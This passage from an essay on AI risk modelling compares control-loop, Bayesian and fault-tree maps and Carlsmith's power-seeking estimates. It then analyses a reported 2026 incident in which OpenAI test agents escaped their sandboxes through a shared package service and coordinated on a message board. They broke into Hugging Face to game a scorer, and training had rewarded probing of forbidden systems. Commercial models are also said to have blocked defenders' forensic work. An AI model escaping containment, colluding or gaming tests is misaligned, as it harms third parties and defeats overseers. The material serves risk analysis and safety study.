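Safety engineers have another reason to draw loops. Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. The people in charge may give the wrong instruction, give it too late or misunderstand what is happening. Touzet and colleagues cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety is a property of a whole system, so checking each component separately can't establish it.

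Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that engineers use to look for such failures. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use both to study AI. (Steve Barrett, the lead author, is not the Barrett who helped to create ASI-PATH.)

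The study's basic diagram is a control loop. A controller sends commands through an actuator to a controlled process, and a sensor sends information back. The arrows represent commands and information, so they don't have the plus and minus signs of a causal loop diagram. Other diagrams show control loops stacked in layers, from operators up to regulators, and neighbouring loops that affect one another. But the detailed analysis covers only the simplest case, in which people control a system that contains an AI and is already in use.

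Barrett and colleagues start with a harm and identify how a command could contribute to it. The command might be missing, unnecessary, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time. They then look for the causes in each part of the loop.

| Part of the loop | Examples of factors they found |
|---|---|
| Controller's rules for acting | Safety limits are missing or out of date; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax a safeguard after a period without accidents; they react too slowly |
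| Controller's understanding of the process | People misjudge the AI's goals or abilities; the AI behaves well only during tests; conditions change and nobody notices |
| Controlled process | The AI ignores commands that conflict with its goals, or disobeys because it recognises that obeying would be unsafe |
| Actuator and sensor | Commands or feedback are wrong, missing or late; the AI manipulates an identity check so that its real controller appears to be an impostor |

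A control system can deteriorate long before it fails. People become complacent after a quiet period, or their understanding of the system goes out of date. Several weaknesses may build up before one event exposes them together. Barrett and colleagues repeat Leveson's warning against fixing only the final trigger. They recommend regular audits, as well as checks whenever the system changes, which could reveal the weaknesses earlier.

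In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in private chats. Staff check samples of its work but miscalculate the error rate, so they make the wrong adjustment. Adding a keyword might also make the agent less accurate overall. An analyst could include these mistakes in a fault tree, but would have to think of them first. The control loop helps the analyst find them by directing attention to what the staff believe, what they can change and what information they receive.

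The study doesn't show that control loops are better than fault trees. Barrett and colleagues didn't compare their framework with others or claim that it is the best. They cite earlier work by Simon Mylius, who found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but fault trees are structured too. They leave out groups of interacting AI agents, self-improving AI and systems with no single controller, so the study covers neither the AI race nor most of gradual disempowerment.

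Barrett and colleagues show that loops and paths can work together. They draw the system as a loop but trace each accident as a path from the hazard back to its causes. They note that such a path may be only the last part of a longer one, because the system is a loop.

### Matching the form to the question

The same two laboratories could give rise to several questions, each of which suits a different kind of diagram.

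| Question | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| Which combinations of failures would let a dangerous model through? | Fault tree |
| How should a test result change the estimated risk? | Influence diagram or Bayesian network |
| Why does testing keep getting shorter? | Causal loop diagram |
| When will testing reach two weeks, and would a minimum prevent it? | Dated copies or a stock-and-flow model |
| Why might staff fail to stop a dangerous model? | Control loop |

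Feedback matters only if it has time to affect the answer. Laboratories racing each other may react to one another many times in two years, so an estimate of how safe models will be by then has to account for the race. Someone estimating whether 12 weeks of testing will reveal a fault in the next model can ignore it, because the testing time is already fixed.

Researchers could test how much the choice of diagram matters by simulating an AI race whose rules they know. They would give four teams the same partial records and the same amount of time. The first team would build an acyclic map without dated copies, the second an acyclic map with them, the third a causal loop diagram, and the fourth a stock-and-flow model. Each team would choose one intervention, and the researchers would try it in the simulation.

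If the first team's choices worked as well as the others', modellers would have little reason to add loops for that kind of decision. If dated copies worked as well as the stock-and-flow model, modellers could choose whichever took less effort. But a simulation would favour the diagrams that most resembled it, so the teams would also need to make predictions about real companies. For example, before a government set a minimum testing time for one developer, the teams could publish forecasts of how long its unregulated rivals would test their next models.

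## Do probabilities make a map more useful?

Two people can agree on every node and arrow of a map and still disagree about whether the danger is worth worrying about. Probabilities show how much they disagree about each node and which of those differences affect the conclusion. They are much less reliable as a forecast of whether catastrophe will happen. A six-step argument is the best example of both points.

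### Six premises and two sets of numbers

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

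Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the six figures. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own figures. He reports their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
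| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
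| All six multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% |

The superforecasters' lower estimate in the bottom row comes from the last three premises, not from doubt that powerful AI is coming. They find the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith does, giving them a combined probability of 42 per cent, compared with his 21 per cent. They give the last three a combined probability of 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent. If Carlsmith adopted their figures for the first three premises, his estimate would double to about 10 per cent, whereas adopting their figures for the last three would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. News that AI was becoming more capable would therefore do little to narrow the disagreement, but evidence about whether people can contain a serious failure might narrow it a great deal.

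The sixth premise is that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. This is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out, so a good record of forecasting elections does little to qualify someone to answer it. Disagreement about this premise alone accounts for a factor of more than two between the estimates.

Carlsmith treats his own numbers as rough. His total was about 1 per cent when he used low values for every premise and about 40 per cent when he used high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He still prefers numbers to a phrase such as "significant risk", because numbers make it easier for readers to say where they disagree.

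### The Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) describes the MTAIR team's interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. The team had once planned to gather outside experts' probabilities for its whole map, but this smaller model uses estimates that Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, had already collected from 12 reviewers of his report. A user sets a slider for each premise, sees the resulting risk and compares it with the reviewers' figures.

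The team hoped that a shared model would help opponents talk to each other, as one had in a dispute over oil platforms off Santa Barbara. For decades, oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and government agencies disagreed about how to decommission the platforms. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, aims and options, 20 of 22 organisations backed the same plan, and California made it law. The comparison only partly holds, because those organisations were deciding what to do with structures that anyone could inspect, whereas Carlsmith's premises concern events without precedent.

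The reviewers' figures imply a median risk of 9.15 per cent, but the individual results vary enormously. The model has blanks for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem. One of them merged several premises and gave a single probability for the combination. A model like this has no slider for someone who thinks the question is badly posed, so it can record disagreement about the numbers much more easily than disagreement about the structure.

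The team fitted a second-order distribution to the estimates because an average would have hidden how much they varied. On the fitted curve, about 10 per cent of experts would put the risk of catastrophe above 17 per cent, and about 5 per cent would put it above 27 per cent.

A smaller example shows how such curves can mislead. Suppose an argument has two premises, and half of all experts rate each premise at 90 per cent while the other half rate it at 10 per cent. If experts' views on the two premises are unrelated, multiplying each expert's two ratings gives 81 per cent for a quarter of them, 9 per cent for half and 1 per cent for a quarter. The median is 9 per cent and the mean is 25 per cent. If everyone had rated both premises at 50 per cent, the median and the mean would both have been 25 per cent, so the spread of opinion lowers the median without changing the mean.

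The team found the same pattern with Carlsmith's figures. As it widened the uncertainty around each premise, the median risk fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, but the mean barely changed. In an earlier essay, a writer using the name Froolow had added uncertainty in a similar way and found that the estimated risk fell. The team considers this fall an illusion, because anyone deciding how much effort to put into prevention should use the mean.

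But the mean stays the same only if the experts' views on different premises are unrelated. If the same people are pessimistic about both premises in the two-premise example, half the experts get 81 per cent and half get 1 per cent, so the mean rises from 25 to 41 per cent. The Analytica model leaves out this effect, though the team acknowledges that the real estimates are probably linked. The reviewers' answers also suggest a link. A quarter of them (three of 12) put the overall risk at 30 per cent or more, while the fitted curve puts only a twentieth of experts above 27 per cent. Twelve people are a small sample, but the curve probably understates how common strong pessimism was.

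Users can also weigh Carlsmith's argument against "outside views", which judge a forecast by comparing it with similar cases and don't follow its individual steps. The team discusses five:

- whether a more intelligent "second species" would displace humans, as humans have displaced other animals;
- how reliable past arguments about existential risk have been;
- whether this century is likely to be the most important in history;
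- how well futurists have predicted large changes in society;
- how often people have overestimated new technologies.

The first of these tends to raise the estimate, and the record of failed predictions tends to lower it. Those predictions may have failed partly because of what the team calls "sleepwalk bias", the habit of forecasting disasters as if nobody will try to prevent them.

The model's user decides how much weight to give each view. If Carlsmith's argument gives 9 per cent and the outside views give 1 per cent, a simple weighted average is 7 per cent when his argument counts three times as much, and 5 per cent when the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside views more influence than they had by default. The model can't settle who is right, but writing the weight down lets critics see it, which they couldn't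 do if someone had quietly adjusted the total.

The workshop participants also questioned the fourth premise. An AI might gain power through manipulation, or legitimately as people delegated more and more to it, without first doing $1 trillion of damage. The participants noted that the third premise can be true in a world that contains some aligned APS systems, which might help people defend themselves. The fourth premise is hard to rate with one slider because a forecaster has to imagine several such worlds and average over them.

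### How premises depend on one another

If an argument has six independent premises, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 12 per cent. If the premises are always true or false together, the chance is 70 per cent. If they tend to exclude one another, it could be zero. A reader can therefore infer very little from the six figures alone. The bow-tie preprint assumed independence, an empirical claim that needed its own evidence.

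Carlsmith avoids the problem in principle by making each figure conditional on the earlier premises. If there were a 70 per cent chance that all six premises were true, and otherwise all six were false, the first would get 70 per cent and each of the others 100 per cent. Multiplying them would correctly give 70 per cent.

Forecasters find it hard to rate each premise as if the earlier ones were true. To rate the fifth, they have to imagine that companies have deployed misaligned systems, which have already caused more damage than several major hurricanes. Someone who keeps thinking about the present world may not adjust far enough. Suppose the correct figures were 70 per cent for the first premise and 95 per cent for each of the other five, which multiply to 54 per cent. A forecaster who started from 70 per cent each time and moved only halfway, to 82.5 per cent, would get 27 per cent.

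Even accurate probabilities for every premise would leave out catastrophes that happen in other ways. If the six independent premises give 12 per cent and a second, independent route has a 10 per cent chance, the total is about 21 per cent. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a lower bound. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise requires. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't try to include catastrophes in which people misuse AI or misaligned AI does not seek power, so his figure is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

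### Do long chains make the danger look smaller?

Some critics think that dividing an argument into many premises makes the final probability too low, because people are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. This error is known as the "multiple-stage fallacy". If a cautious forecaster gave 95 per cent to each of ten premises that were all certain, the combined probability would be about 60 per cent. An analyst could make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding enough steps.

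The superforecasters' results fit this worry. Their median estimate for the whole argument was 1 per cent, about five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. This isn't a clean test, though, because multiplying a group's medians can give a figure that no member would get from their own estimates.

Carlsmith's main reply, in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that leaving a claim whole can cause the opposite error by hiding how many things the claim requires. A person who simply asks whether AI will take over may picture one vivid story and forget that every step of it has to happen. Some outcomes do need many conditions, and for those a low product is correct.

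Carlsmith also tried shorter and more positive versions of the argument. One has only three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again gives about 5 per cent. Another states each premise as a way things could go well and gives about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. He says the exercise does little to rule out bias, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions and had become used to thinking in six steps. Researchers could learn more by giving each version to a different group of forecasters who had not seen the others.

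Nate Soares, of MIRI, raises a related objection. Carlsmith lists what must happen for catastrophe to occur, but Soares thinks it more natural to list what must go right for people to survive. If survival needed six independent successes, each with a 70 per cent chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 88 per cent. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint, that the report is about avoiding catastrophe when it should be about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

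The two lists make different arguments. Negating each of Carlsmith's premises doesn't change his answer, as long as the probabilities change to match, but saying that survival needs six successes adds a new claim about how the world works. The MTAIR team sees some merit in both views. People got through earlier dangers without a complete plan, which suggests that a list of required successes may be too demanding. But if many companies could each cause a catastrophe, a single failure might be enough. The team suggests building both kinds of model and comparing them. That seems right, because changing the probabilities within one model can't settle a dispute about how the model should be structured.

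### Automating the work

Turning each argument into a model by hand would take a lot of work, so Meyer tries to automate it with language models, in two stages. In the first, the language model lists a paper's claims, and which claims support which, in a notation called ArgDown. The software then generates questions about how likely each claim is. In the second stage, the answers go into an extended notation, BayesDown, from which the software draws a Bayesian network. A person can check the structure before any numbers go in.

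Meyer demonstrates the system on a textbook example about whether rain or a sprinkler made the grass wet, and then on Carlsmith's argument. To check its accuracy, he compares the Carlsmith network with the MTAIR team's version and uses networks that people extracted by hand. He also tests the system with adversarial examples. In an appendix, he calls the idea of a single correct network for comparison a "chimera", because careful readers can legitimately draw different networks from the same text.

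A close match with a human reader would show that the software had read the paper faithfully, but the paper's probabilities could still be poor. Carlsmith's report is also an unusually easy case, since he numbers his premises and gives each a probability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper, which Meyer includes as an example of extraction by hand, has no probabilities, so someone has to supply them. If a language model does, the finished network may look just as authoritative as one that uses an author's own figures. Each number should therefore have a label showing whether it came from the paper, another expert or the software.

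The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, illustrates the same problem with a feedback model in which AI capability multiplies by 2.5 each year and safety by 1.2. After five years, the ratio of capability to safety would have grown about 39-fold. If safety multiplied by 1.5 each year instead, the ratio would grow only about 13-fold. Because the result depends almost entirely on these two rates, each needs a traceable source that explains what somebody measured. "Capability" could mean computing power, test scores or the length of task an AI can finish, and safety has no obvious unit. Readers could also mistake a guessed growth rate for a measurement, which is less likely with Carlsmith's 65 per cent because he presents it as a personal judgement.

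### Separating evidence from ignorance

A probability of 25 per cent can come from someone who knows the subject well or someone who knows almost nothing about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that analysts should report this difference in knowledge. The brief, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, and you know nothing about the other three.

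You have seen a star on one of the six sides, so the evidence supports a probability of one in six. Lohn calls this Belief. You have also seen two sides without a star, so Plausibility, the share that the evidence does not rule out, is four in six. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, and it would disappear if you saw all six sides. If you went only by the three sides you have seen, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three.

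Lohn suggests recording an expert's view of AI risk as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Figures of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 give a probability of 25 per cent, and so do figures of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. But an expert with the first set has strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence of any kind and considers catastrophe almost entirely plausible.

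Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and concerned groups, whose estimates of 0.1 and 25 per cent differ by a factor of 250. The two groups could in theory have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics might then have a certainty of 0.4995 that it won't happen, and the concerned group only 0.0015, so they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim that they do, because nobody asked them the extra questions. Judging by the reasons both groups gave, the concerned group probably did see more evidence for catastrophe.

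The method has trouble combining experts' judgements. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. If neither knows how to assign the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 per cent and its Plausibility is 100 per cent. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4 per cent for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. Lohn acknowledges that the several ways of combining judgements can give different, sometimes strange results, and treats this as an important shortcoming.

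When ignorance is extreme, a little more evidence can also change the implied probability a lot. If the expert with figures of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 raised the first to 0.002 and lowered ignorance to 0.995, the probability would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. Lohn could fairly reply that a figure based on so little evidence ought to look unstable.

A more serious problem is that the new measures are harder to check. Anyone can score a probability after the event, but a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 would be consistent with almost any outcome. Lohn says that the main aim is to think and communicate clearly about risk, with accuracy second. He recommends still asking experts for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Carlsmith's model could easily include both questions beside each slider. The answers would show which premises'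 probabilities might change a lot after a little research.

### Narrow questions or one broad question

Risk modellers also disagree about whether experts should give probabilities for many small steps or one estimate of the final harm. Using the first approach for a cyberattack, experts might estimate how likely a particular type of attacker is to carry out one technique against one kind of target, given help from an AI that can solve security problems of a certain difficulty. The modellers then combine these estimates with the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage from each successful attack.

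Modellers who favour narrow questions say experts find them easier to think about and agree on. If the question is broad, experts may each picture a different scenario. A detailed model built from narrow questions also shows which step contributes most to the risk, so a company knows where a safeguard would help.

Critics reply that agreement on small questions can be misleading. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the modeller has decided for them. The steps may also interact. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $50 million. If AI doubles the success rate, the model predicts $100 million. But higher profits might attract three times as many attempts, raising the total to $300 million, or the victims might improve their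 defences until the success rate was back at 5 per cent. An expert estimating the total directly could allow for both reactions, but a model with fixed inputs can't, and adding the missing links would mean asking experts for still more numbers.

The modellers concede that errors in combining the steps might cancel out the benefit of asking narrower questions. It may be best to use both a step-by-step model and a broad estimate. If an expert's broad estimate is five times the model's result, as the superforecasters' was, researchers should find out why before publishing either figure.

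In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a third approach, called conditional trees. An expert names earlier events that would change the forecast, and forecasters then estimate the risk of catastrophe if each event happens and if it does not. The tree is meant to find the most informative questions, so it doesn't have to include every step toward catastrophe.

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and compares two such questions. The first has a 10 per cent chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 23 per cent, while a no would lower it to 3 per cent. On average, the answer would move the estimate by 3.6 percentage points. The second is equally likely to come out either way and would move the estimate to 6 or 4 per cent, a change of one point. The first question is much more useful to ask, even though the answer will probably be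 no.

This method measures how much forecasters expect to learn, which they may misjudge. Testing their accuracy requires comparing their probabilities with what happens. Researchers could randomly divide experts into two groups and ask both to forecast next year's damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. One group would estimate it directly, and the other would work through a detailed model. The researchers would then score both groups' final forecasts and the second group's forecast for each intermediate node. If the second group did well on the nodes but badly on the total, the problem would be how the model combined them. If it did badly on both, the smaller questions were no easier to forecast than the total.

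A common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and one of 40 per cent scores 0.36, so scores on a few dozen nodes can show who is better at judging them. The final outcome is almost useless for comparing forecasters, because if there is no catastrophe by 2070, an estimate of 5 per cent will score 0.0025 and one of 1 per cent will score 0.0001.

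Scoring only the early nodes wouldn't settle the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. On their original figures, if his first three premises came true, he would put the risk at about 25 per cent and they would put it at about 0.5 per cent. The most useful nodes to score would be smaller versions of the fourth and fifth premises. For example, forecasters could estimate how often an AI system that has already done $1 million of damage will reach $10 million before anyone stops it.

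## What the maps left out, compared with later events

None of the catastrophes on these maps has happened, so events can test only the steps that lead towards them. A fair comparison has to count misses as well as matches, credit each map only with what was published before the event, and allow for the map's stated scope. Barrett and Baum set out to map superintelligence, so it was not a mistake to leave out attacks by less capable AI. But a company that planned its safeguards from their map alone might have had no defence against such an attack.

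The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must break into software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from most other agents. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products to find the limit of the models' abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

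The sandboxes shared one service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned that service into a message board and a route to the internet. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that were already public. Over the next three days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers appears to have been small. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of this kind.

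Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and one coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. Of 533 agents that had already spent several hours on the board, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack.

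The two accounts differ on motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right flag but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. In both accounts, the agents broke into other people's computers to get a better score. This fits Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing AI, which the makers of ASI-PATH cited in 2017, better than it fits a plan to take power.

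Outsiders know this much because OpenAI gave the investigators access. OpenAI also agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report. There was so much data that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also say that they edited some of the report to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions. The counts are therefore rough, but the messages are strong evidence that the agents under investigation cooperated.

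### Many agents and one shared service

ASI-PATH begins with a seed AI that improves itself, but Barrett and Baum also allow for more than one superintelligence. They include networks of AIs among the routes to a seed AI, and mention an AI that copies itself and coordinates the copies. They also mention escape by a route that the designers failed to anticipate, as happened in July. In their map, cooperation matters as a way to reach superintelligence, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm by cooperating although they were far from superintelligent.

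A sandbox that can hold one agent may fail to hold a thousand. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular hole. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70 per cent. Only one or two are likely to get out if the agents can't communicate, but if they share a message board, an agent that finds the hole can tell the others, and all 1,200 could get out.

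Cooperation between agents also complicates what ASI-PATH calls AI enforcement, in which some AIs restrain others. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in an attack led by a different model, so a guard might join the AIs it is meant to restrain even if it is built on a different model. Agents also took up goals that other agents passed to them. In one case, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system and paused, but another agent posted "GO" on their shared board with a six-minute deadline. An AI guard that read the same board might also be persuaded to help the agents it was supposed to restrain.

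The attack also exposed a weakness in how fault trees and bow-ties treat barriers. Isolation from the internet and isolation from other agents both depended on the package service, so a flaw in that one service could defeat both, even though they looked like separate barriers. The bow-tie preprint had warned about linked failures a month before the attack, though.

### Recovery, and relapse

MTAIR's team acknowledged in 2021 that its model left out recovery from a temporary loss of control. Hugging Face's recovery from an intrusion shows what the missing part might have contained. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, removed the attacker, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, all before it knew whose agents were responsible. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the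 break-in.

The company then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it says would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. It succeeded by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own computers. ASI-PATH has no intervention for this kind of defence. Barrett and Baum mention containment by the rest of society in a footnote but say they do not model it as a way of reducing risk.

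OpenAI's own recovery went less well. On 5 July it took the compromised package service offline, and rebuilding the service cleared the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day. On 19 July agents running another unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

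By one reasonable standard, OpenAI had recovered on 7 July, but it had lost control again by 8 July. A yes-or-no box for recovery would therefore be misleading. A better map would have an arrow from recovery back to loss of control. An acyclic map such as MTAIR's can't contain that loop, so it would need copies of both nodes for different dates.

Hugging Face's success also gives only limited reassurance. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The agents also seem to have become less interested because they found little that would help them fool the scorer. The defenders may have had a much easier job than they would against agents trying to keep control of the system.

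### Where the delays were

The AI Safety Camp model, posted in June 2026 before the attack, stresses the delay between an AI incident and a law that limits AI. OpenAI's published dates show how long some of the steps took.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI blocks the test (20 July) | About 55 |
| An alert leads staff to the message board and the test behind it (27 June) | OpenAI blocks the test (20 July) | 23 |
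| Agents break into Hugging Face (11 July) | Hugging Face cuts them off (13 July) | 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack (16 July) | OpenAI discloses its part (21 July) | 5 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack (20 July) | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model (25 July) | 5 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (11 July) | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish full reports (26 August) | 46 |

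The longest delay began inside OpenAI, well before the attack. On 27 June, on-call staff linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. When OpenAI's security team dealt with the compromised service on 5 July, the leaders responsible did not know the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

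In the camp's model, warnings weaken as they pass from an incident to a government. The team's notes mention alarm among experts and weak protection for whistleblowers, so the team did consider people inside companies. But the most important failure in June was that leaders had not heard about the message board that staff had seen. A law requiring OpenAI to report serious incidents might have had no effect at that stage, because the people responsible for filing the report did not know there was anything to report.

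The team's emphasis on transparency looks sound, since outsiders could not have measured these delays without OpenAI's dates. But the newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. The case therefore shows what a company can disclose voluntarily, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a transparency law would work on a company that did not want to comply.

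### When the company itself applies the brake

In the camp's core loops, public grievance leads to regulation, which limits AI capabilities. After the attack, some of the first limits came from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had halted some training after its models hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In August, OpenAI said its new security standards came with "great cost and delays to frontier research".

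In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October.

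A map of these events would need a short balancing loop:

AI capability →(+) incidents →(+) pauses by the company →(−) AI capability

This loop can act within days and needs no new law. Its weakness is that the company decides when each pause ends. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent a month and a two-week pause stops all progress, which OpenAI's pause did not do. A year after the pause began, capability would be about 5 per cent lower than it would have been without the pause. Such a pause would delay the danger but leave the growth rate unchanged, unless the new safeguards also made every later training run slower or more expensive.

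Besides the attack, OpenAI had another reason for restraint. It had concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives both as background to several changes in the company's safety practices. OpenAI may also have acted partly because it expected public anger or new laws. If so, the camp's longer chain affected the company before any law passed.

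Lawmakers also called for measures to reduce AI risks after the recent incidents, according to a news article on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office. The article describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. This resembles the start of the camp's chain, but the Act is only a proposal and does not limit anything. It is also hard to know how much the attack contributed to the proposal, since politicians may use a dramatic event to promote a bill they already wanted.

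Schneier suggests two paths that the camp's core loops omit. He asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. A prosecution would not require a new law. He also argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. An incident blamed on a rival state might increase distrust and speed up the AI race, so the arrow from incidents to restraint could be negative instead of positive.

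### A loop through training

ASI-PATH and MTAIR both include self-improvement, in which AI helps to design better AI. The attack provides little evidence about that process, but it does reveal a different loop. During training, some agents found forbidden shortcuts, such as searching for hidden files or probing network settings. Some of these shortcuts earned rewards, which made similar behaviour more likely:

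Probing forbidden systems →(+) rewards →(+) probing forbidden systems

OpenAI found that such probing increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and thinks this may have made the later attack more likely. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. MTAIR's module on learned optimisation comes close to describing this, since its maze-solving AI learns the wrong goal from flawed training. But the module treats the mismatch in goals as either present or absent, and has no loop that could represent bad behaviour that increases over time, as it did at OpenAI.

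Faulty tasks made things worse. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. The 2025 control-loop study by Barrett and colleagues would have drawn attention to bad instructions and to staff with an outdated view of the system. But its detailed analysis excluded groups of interacting agents, so it would not have covered the message board.

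Whether AI can speed up AI research is a separate question. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. But the agents were researching how to cheat, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They also blocked one another's work and sometimes crashed their own systems. Their efforts to cheat did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test lacked the check they were trying to evade.

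Defenders also used AI, as both the MTAIR and AI Safety Camp teams had expected. AI agents helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack, helped Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and found flaws in OpenAI's defences. These examples show AI speeding up safety work, but not a sustained acceleration in AI development, and OpenAI's pauses are evidence against one. Showing such an acceleration would require measuring how much research AI finishes without human help, and whether better AI then arrives sooner. Even if AI wrote most of a laboratory's code, the laboratory could still have to wait for computing power or for people to check the results.

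### Map by map

| Map | What it contained before the attack | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
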